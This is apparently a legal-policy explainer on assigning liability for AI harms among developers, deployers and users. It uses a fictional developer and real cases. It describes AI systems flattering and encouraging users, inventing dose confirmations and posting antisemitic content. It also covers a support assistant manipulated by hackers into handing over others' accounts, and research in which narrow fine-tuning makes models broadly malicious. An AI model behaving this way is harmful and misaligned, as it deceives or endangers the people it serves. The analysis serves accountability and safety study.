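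The tool claim can also harm users. If the agent is only a tool, the shopper is the one who enters Amazon's site and breaks its rules. The August ruling left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, in September, people who had sent it shopping saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A developer that calls its agent the user's tool should therefore tell users which websites prohibit it.

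### Facts that weaken the tool claim

Four kinds of fact do most to move responsibility back towards the developer. Each has its own documents, and each is easy to overstate.

| Fact | What to ask for | How people overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer could foresee the misuse | Test reports, earlier complaints, usage policies | Treating a ban on a use as proof of carelessness |
| The logs contained repeated warnings | Every automated flag, with its date, its score and what happened next | Treating one flag as knowledge of a plan |
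| The AI encouraged the user | The whole conversation, and the same prompts run again on the same version | Quoting the worst ten lines out of thousands |
| The developer could have intervened | Records of suspended accounts, and the review rules in force that day | Relying on a safeguard that the developer added later |

Encouragement is the most damaging of the four, because it contradicts the claim that the purpose came from the user. Encouragement also mattered in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), where the Supreme Court held that a company that promotes its file-sharing software for copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement, even if the software also has lawful uses. But Grokster encouraged infringement through its staff and advertising, whereas a chatbot's encouragement comes from a model whose developer may have tried to prevent it. A plaintiff would need to connect the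 encouragement to a choice the developer made, such as rewarding agreement with users during training.

Whether Brindle should warn the police about flagged users depends partly on how many flags are false. Suppose 50 of its 50 million users are planning violence, and its automated monitor flags 45 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless users. That makes about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged user in 1,000 is dangerous. Brindle could fairly say that a single flag was almost no evidence of danger, and that reporting every flagged user to the police would do great harm.

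Accounts with repeated flags are more practical to review. If 400 accounts had 20 or more flags in a month, and 30 of those accounts belonged to people planning violence, about one in 13 would be a real case. Ten reviewers could read 40 accounts each. If Brindle had the list and nobody opened it, the number of false alarms would be a weak excuse.

These facts should come from the period before the harm and concern the user in question. Brindle's claim that its chatbot is only a tool still holds against the pensioners who received the fraudster's letter if the fraudster made one ordinary request and revealed nothing about the scheme. The claim would be much weaker if the fraudster had explained the scheme, the monitor had flagged the account 25 times, and the chatbot had recommended writing to people over 80 because they were less likely to check.

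## Assigning responsibility when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend

When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write false invoices, assigning responsibility can start with the fraudster, who intended the harm. In an alignment failure, neither the user nor the developer wanted what the model did. California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI itself, but an injured person still has to find out whose decisions produced the behaviour by tracing it to the stage where it arose and asking who controlled that stage, what they knew and what they could have done.

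### Six stages to check

| Stage | Who usually controls it | Evidence that the fault arose there | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's developer | The behaviour appears before any later training, and similar text is common in the data | The developer |
| Later training | The model's developer | The behaviour appears between two versions, and the training rewarded it | The developer |
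| System instructions | Whoever runs the application | The behaviour stops when someone removes certain lines | The application's operator |
| A customer's fine-tuning | The customer, sometimes on the developer's computers | The fine-tuned model misbehaves and the original does not | The customer has the examples; the developer may have both versions |
| Connected tools | Whoever built the application | A tool returned false information, or gave the model powers it did not need | The operator and the tool's supplier |
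| The user's requests | The user | The behaviour follows only unusual requests | The operator's logs and the user's own copy |

An investigator can work through the stages in four steps.

1. **Save everything as it was.** This includes the model version, the system instructions, the tool settings and the whole conversation. A test on a later version proves little.
2. **Reproduce the failure.** Run the same conversation many times, because a model's answers vary.
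3. **Change one stage at a time.** Start with the changes that are easiest to undo. Reword the request, disconnect the tools and remove the system instructions line by line. Then replace the fine-tuned model with the original, and the current version with the previous one.
4. **Test combinations.** Some faults appear only when two stages meet.

Suppose a hospital-software firm's application starts telling nurses that a doctor has confirmed a dose when the record contains no confirmation. The errors began after Brindle, a fictional developer, updated its model. The firm has not changed its instructions to the model, which are to answer in one short sentence. An expert runs 1,000 tests of each combination of model version and instructions.

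| Version of Brindle's model | False confirmations without the firm's instruction | False confirmations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 3 |
| After the update | 4 | 80 |

Neither the update nor the instruction does much damage alone, so each company could truthfully say that its own part had passed its tests. Reed and colleagues warn that a risk can arise when technologies from several suppliers interact, and may stay hidden until someone uses the finished system. The next questions in this example are whether Brindle announced the update and whether the firm repeated its tests before adopting it.

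A diagram of the chain helps in larger cases. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) draws a decision process as a network. Each point is a piece of information, such as an application form, and each arrow is a step at which a person or program turns it into something else. An investigator can then follow an error along the arrows to everything that depended on it. The paper applies the method to a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation, covering both the supplier's software and the employer's own procedure. The researchers developed the method themselves and did not compare it with another, so the paper is better evidence that the method is usable than that it improves on alternatives.

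### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to later training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One added a reward signal (a score that makes some kinds of answer more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

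Users supplied the ratings, but OpenAI chose to train on them and decided how much they counted. It acknowledged that interpreting the feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

OpenAI's account also says that before the release its automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company says it had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in the release process, and that it went ahead because of the users' reactions.

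In a negligence case, the testers' unease would be weak evidence by itself, because vague doubts about tone do not show that they considered the model dangerous. The lack of a sycophancy test would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI had already identified the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models had a section against sycophancy.

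OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT could mislead an investigator looking for the cause of its flattery. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system instructions, which reduced much of the problem, and the next day it began restoring the earlier model. The improvement after the first change doesn't prove that the instructions were at fault, because new instructions can suppress behaviour that came from training. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared the instructions from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery, but OpenAI might have made some of those changes to fix it.

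OpenAI controlled both the model and the application, so it was responsible for the update whether the fault lay in the model or in ChatGPT's instructions. The difference would matter to another company that had built on the same version, because only a fault in the model would have affected that company's users.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. That promise makes a similar failure harder to excuse now than in April 2025.

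### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had added outdated instructions to the bot. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours.

xAI said that it had found the cause by experiment, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. Willison (2025) reproduces the three passages it identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

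The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes xAI as attributing the behavior to a change to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" that was "independent of the underlying language model". "Upstream" here refers to code that runs before the bot answers, not to a company nearer to the model's training. xAI had developed both the model and the bot, so blaming the instructions moved the fault from one part of its own work to another.

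xAI's claim that the update was independent of the model could mean that the update did not alter the model, which is plausible. It could also mean that the model did not contribute to the posts, but xAI's experiments cannot establish that. They showed that this model's posts depended on those three passages in its instructions. None of the passages contains an instruction to praise Hitler, so another model might have followed them by being merely rude. An investigator could give several models the same instructions and the same posts to answer. If only Grok's model produced antisemitic replies, its training contributed.

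Two days before xAI's explanation, Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably both played a role. Czopek also reported that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That instruction is not among the three that xAI later blamed. The record of changes would show which instructions were active when Grok wrote each post.

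xAI holds that record. US lawmakers asked for some of it in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), including whether tests before the update had shown any warning signs. They also asked about an incident in May, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". xAI had promised then that nobody would be able to change the instructions without review. The earlier incident is important evidence, because after May xAI could hardly call it unforeseeable that a change to the instructions might produce such posts.

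### Meta's support assistant

The "connected tools" stage was central to an incident that began in April 2026, in which hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account and the retailer Sephora's. This was partly misuse, since the hackers wanted the result, but the assistant also acted against the interests of the account holders it was supposed to help.

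*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) records Meta as both the provider and the deployer of the assistant. Meta had built it and connected it to a system that could reset passwords, so there was no need to separate Meta's role from another company's.

Responsibility would be harder to assign if Meta had built the assistant on a model from Brindle. Brindle would have controlled how easily strangers could manipulate the model, but Meta would still have decided that a conversation was enough to change who controlled an account. Most of the responsibility would stay with Meta, because a separate identity check would have stopped the attack even if the model was easy to manipulate. Brindle's share would grow if it had advertised the model as safe for account recovery, or had known of the weakness and not told Meta.

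### Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a model for one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

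Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, which they had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, though neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use.

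The comparison groups make the experiment convincing. A model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. The misaligned model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the flawed code, as well as from the code itself.

Later researchers varied the data and the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four large models.

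| Study | Training set and models | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | 6,000 wrong answers in each field; GPT-4o | Correct answers to the same kinds of question | Broad misalignment after wrong answers, none after correct ones |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 5,400 examples of insecure code; GPT-4o and 12 open models | Secure code | Found in GPT-4o and consistently in 2 of the 12 open models |
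| *Persona-Model Collapse* | Insecure code; GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models | Secure code | Less aligned answers after insecure code in all four |

The results differ partly because the models differ in size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the only open models consistently affected had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse* tested only large models, so its four-out-of-four result may not hold for small ones.

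**The original developer's part.** Fine-tuning seems to bring out something the original training put there. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found patterns inside four open models that became stronger after harmful fine-tuning. When they artificially strengthened single patterns in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a training collection for text that activated these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

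This is evidence that the upstream stage contributes, but not that the developer was careless. Stories about villains are a large part of human writing, and a model trained without them would be worse at many harmless tasks. It is fairer to examine the developer's warnings. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards. If this became a reliable test, developers could tell customers which models needed extra care.

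The customer chooses the training examples and decides how long to train. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant misalignment. A customer who saves and tests intermediate versions can therefore often stop training before misalignment becomes significant.

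Not everyone can take that precaution. The researchers could not inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o because OpenAI does not release them. They could only make each training step smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. A developer that controls access to these versions controls one of the customer's best safeguards, which is a reason for the developer to share responsibility for checking them.

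Repair may also require little training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on 200 harmless examples. But a model that seems repaired, or was never obviously broken, still needs testing in the setting where people will use it. A hospital application, for example, should be tested with hospital instructions and notes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data. These models looked well behaved in standard tests but gave more misaligned answers when the system instructions concerned coding.

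### How little computation this takes

A set of 6,000 examples averaging 500 tokens each contains 3 million tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on that set takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify Brindle's model before it became the provider of the modified version. The small fine-tune uses roughly one seven-millionth of that. Brindle's own model has four times as many parameters, so fine-tuning it on the same examples would take 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. The hospital-software firm's actual fine-tuning used about 140 times as much.

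A company therefore cannot cite the small amount of computation it used as evidence that its fine-tuning was harmless. The results do not mean that small fine-tunes are usually dangerous, because the experimenters deliberately chose harmful examples, and the controls trained on good examples did not show the effect. Nor do the results justify lowering the EU's threshold to 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would classify almost every business that adapts a large model, including careful ones, as a model provider.

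The experiments also don't establish that the customer alone is to blame. If the firm had trained Brindle's model on notes full of wrong doses, its choice of data would be the most obvious mistake. But if Brindle knew that training on wrong doses could make its model hostile in general, and sold fine-tuning without a warning, the firm could fairly say that it had expected the model to get doses wrong but not to become hostile.

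### Roles in a study of 1,901 incidents

Experiments can separate the stages of a failure, but public reports of real incidents rarely contain enough detail to do so. In their November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and asked whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident.

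The researchers assigned roles from news articles and incident records, following the EU AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. They also recorded an upstream provider, meaning the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. The coder had to identify the component before its supplier, because the product in the headline is not always the part that failed.

The study's rules sometimes contradicted the databases. One database listed the hackers in the Instagram case as deployers alongside Meta, but the study counted only Meta.

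An AI model did most of the coding, and a second model repeated a sample of it. Agreement was higher for providers (0.86 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) than for deployers (0.66 to 0.84). It is apparently harder to tell from an article who was using a system than who made it.

In half of the 1,901 incidents, no company involved had disclosed that kind of risk before the incident or in its next report. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they were only the provider, 38% where they were both provider and deployer, and 24% where they were only the deployer. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that deployers rely on general warnings about defective products. These may miss risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing a system without telling the companies that use it.

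The main results left out upstream providers. When the researchers added them, they gained 53 incidents, and the share of undisclosed risks barely changed, at 50.1%. The 53 incidents don't measure how many failures upstream companies caused. The sample covers only companies that file with the commission, so it excludes OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A company can also supply the component that failed without being at fault.

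Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Someone tracing a failure therefore can't rely on an announcement and will probably need a court order, a regulator's request or a contractual right to see the records.

### The case for upstream duties

One argument for putting duties on the model's developer is that deployers cannot guard against failures they never hear about. Reed and colleagues explain that companies in the chain often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons.

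Control is another factor in assigning responsibility. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out that few companies can train the largest models, which gives those companies great influence over everyone who builds on the models. A small customer can rarely negotiate for better tests or longer notice of updates.

The economic argument is that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 200 firms build on Brindle's model, and a flaw makes it invent confirmations in every kind of application. Brindle could find the flaw with one €2 million set of tests. If each firm tested for it separately at €50,000, the total would be €10 million, and some firms would miss it.

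Developers argue that they cannot foresee every use, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues accept that foreseeability is a basic limit on legal liability. This is a good defence when the harm is specific to one customer's setting, but a poor one when the harm comes from a general tendency that the developer has already measured, such as flattery or invented facts.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer's continuing control over a model can also worry its customers. In early 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's refusal to allow uses such as mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security functions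 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The judges saw danger in a developer's power to change a model after delivery, which supporters of upstream duties treat as a reason to hold the developer responsible. The developer can use that power to correct a fault, but also to remove something the customer depends on. The ruling makes it harder for a developer to tell one audience that it keeps its models safe through constant oversight and another that it has no influence once a customer is using them.

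The decision has limited force in an injury case. It concerned a law on government purchasing, and the majority accepted that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable without requiring proof that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief that the government made a second designation under a different statute. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism with that designation. After the Washington ruling, Anthropic said it was considering all its options, including further review.

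A contract can reduce this conflict by giving the developer the right to make urgent safety changes while requiring notice of all changes, a record of what each one did, and access to the old version for a fixed period. After a failure, an investigator could also use those terms to determine who could have changed the model and when.

### The case for downstream duties

The company that builds or uses an application knows how the model is used there. The hospital-software firm knows that nurses read its screen at three in the morning, that they rarely open the full record, and that a false "confirmed" can lead to an overdose. Brindle, which sells the same model to travel agents, does not know these things. The firm can also add precautions outside the model, such as displaying the doctor's signature next to the answer.

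Testing the model alone cannot replace this knowledge. Brännström and colleagues warn against assuming that a whole decision process is fair because one component passed a fairness test. The same caution applies to safety, as the 80 false confirmations in the hospital example illustrate.

Relying on downstream companies is a weak solution because many of them cannot do the job. Reed and colleagues describe them as often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the information gap between companies in the supply chain, and that requiring providers to disclose more does not solve the problem of divided responsibility. A firm may receive 300 pages of documentation and still not know which parts matter to its users, such as nurses.

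The downstream company should therefore answer for what only it could know, but not for defects that it had no practical means of finding.

### The case for joint liability

Component makers' liability in the US depends on treating the component and the finished product as separate things. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that fine-tuning undermines this separation because it changes the component itself. No expert can divide a fine-tuned model's behaviour between the company that built the model and the company that fine-tuned it, so courts have to study every modification, which is slow and expensive.

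Joint liability spares the injured person much of the work of dividing responsibility, because each responsible company owes the full amount and the companies argue afterwards about how to split it. The rule matters most when one company can't pay its share. Suppose a patient wins €400,000, and a court puts the hospital-software firm's share at 70% and Brindle's at 30%. If the firm has only €100,000 left, the patient can collect the other €300,000 from Brindle.

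| Rule | The firm pays | Brindle pays | The patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | €100,000 | €120,000 | €220,000 |
| Joint liability | €100,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 |

Brindle could object that it is paying €180,000 for another company's mistakes, and that developers facing this risk would refuse small customers or forbid fine-tuning. The objection is fair if Brindle's part was trivial, but less persuasive if its model helped cause the injury. Someone has to bear the loss from the firm's insolvency, and the patient could not choose a safer supplier or insure against a bad one, whereas Brindle can check its customers' insurance before it sells to hospitals.

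Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility between the companies according to each one's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent the harm. The regulated business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, which suits suppliers such as Microsoft, which sells AI to such businesses and helped fund the research. The four criteria are sensible in any case, and could guide the split without making the regulated business primarily responsible.

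In the hospital example, both companies contributed to the false confirmations, since these became common only when Brindle's update was combined with the firm's instruction. If Brindle released the update without notice, it should bear most of the loss, because only Brindle knew that anything had changed. If it gave 30 days' notice, kept the old version available and warned that short answers had become less reliable, the firm should bear most of the loss, because it could have found the fault with an afternoon of testing.
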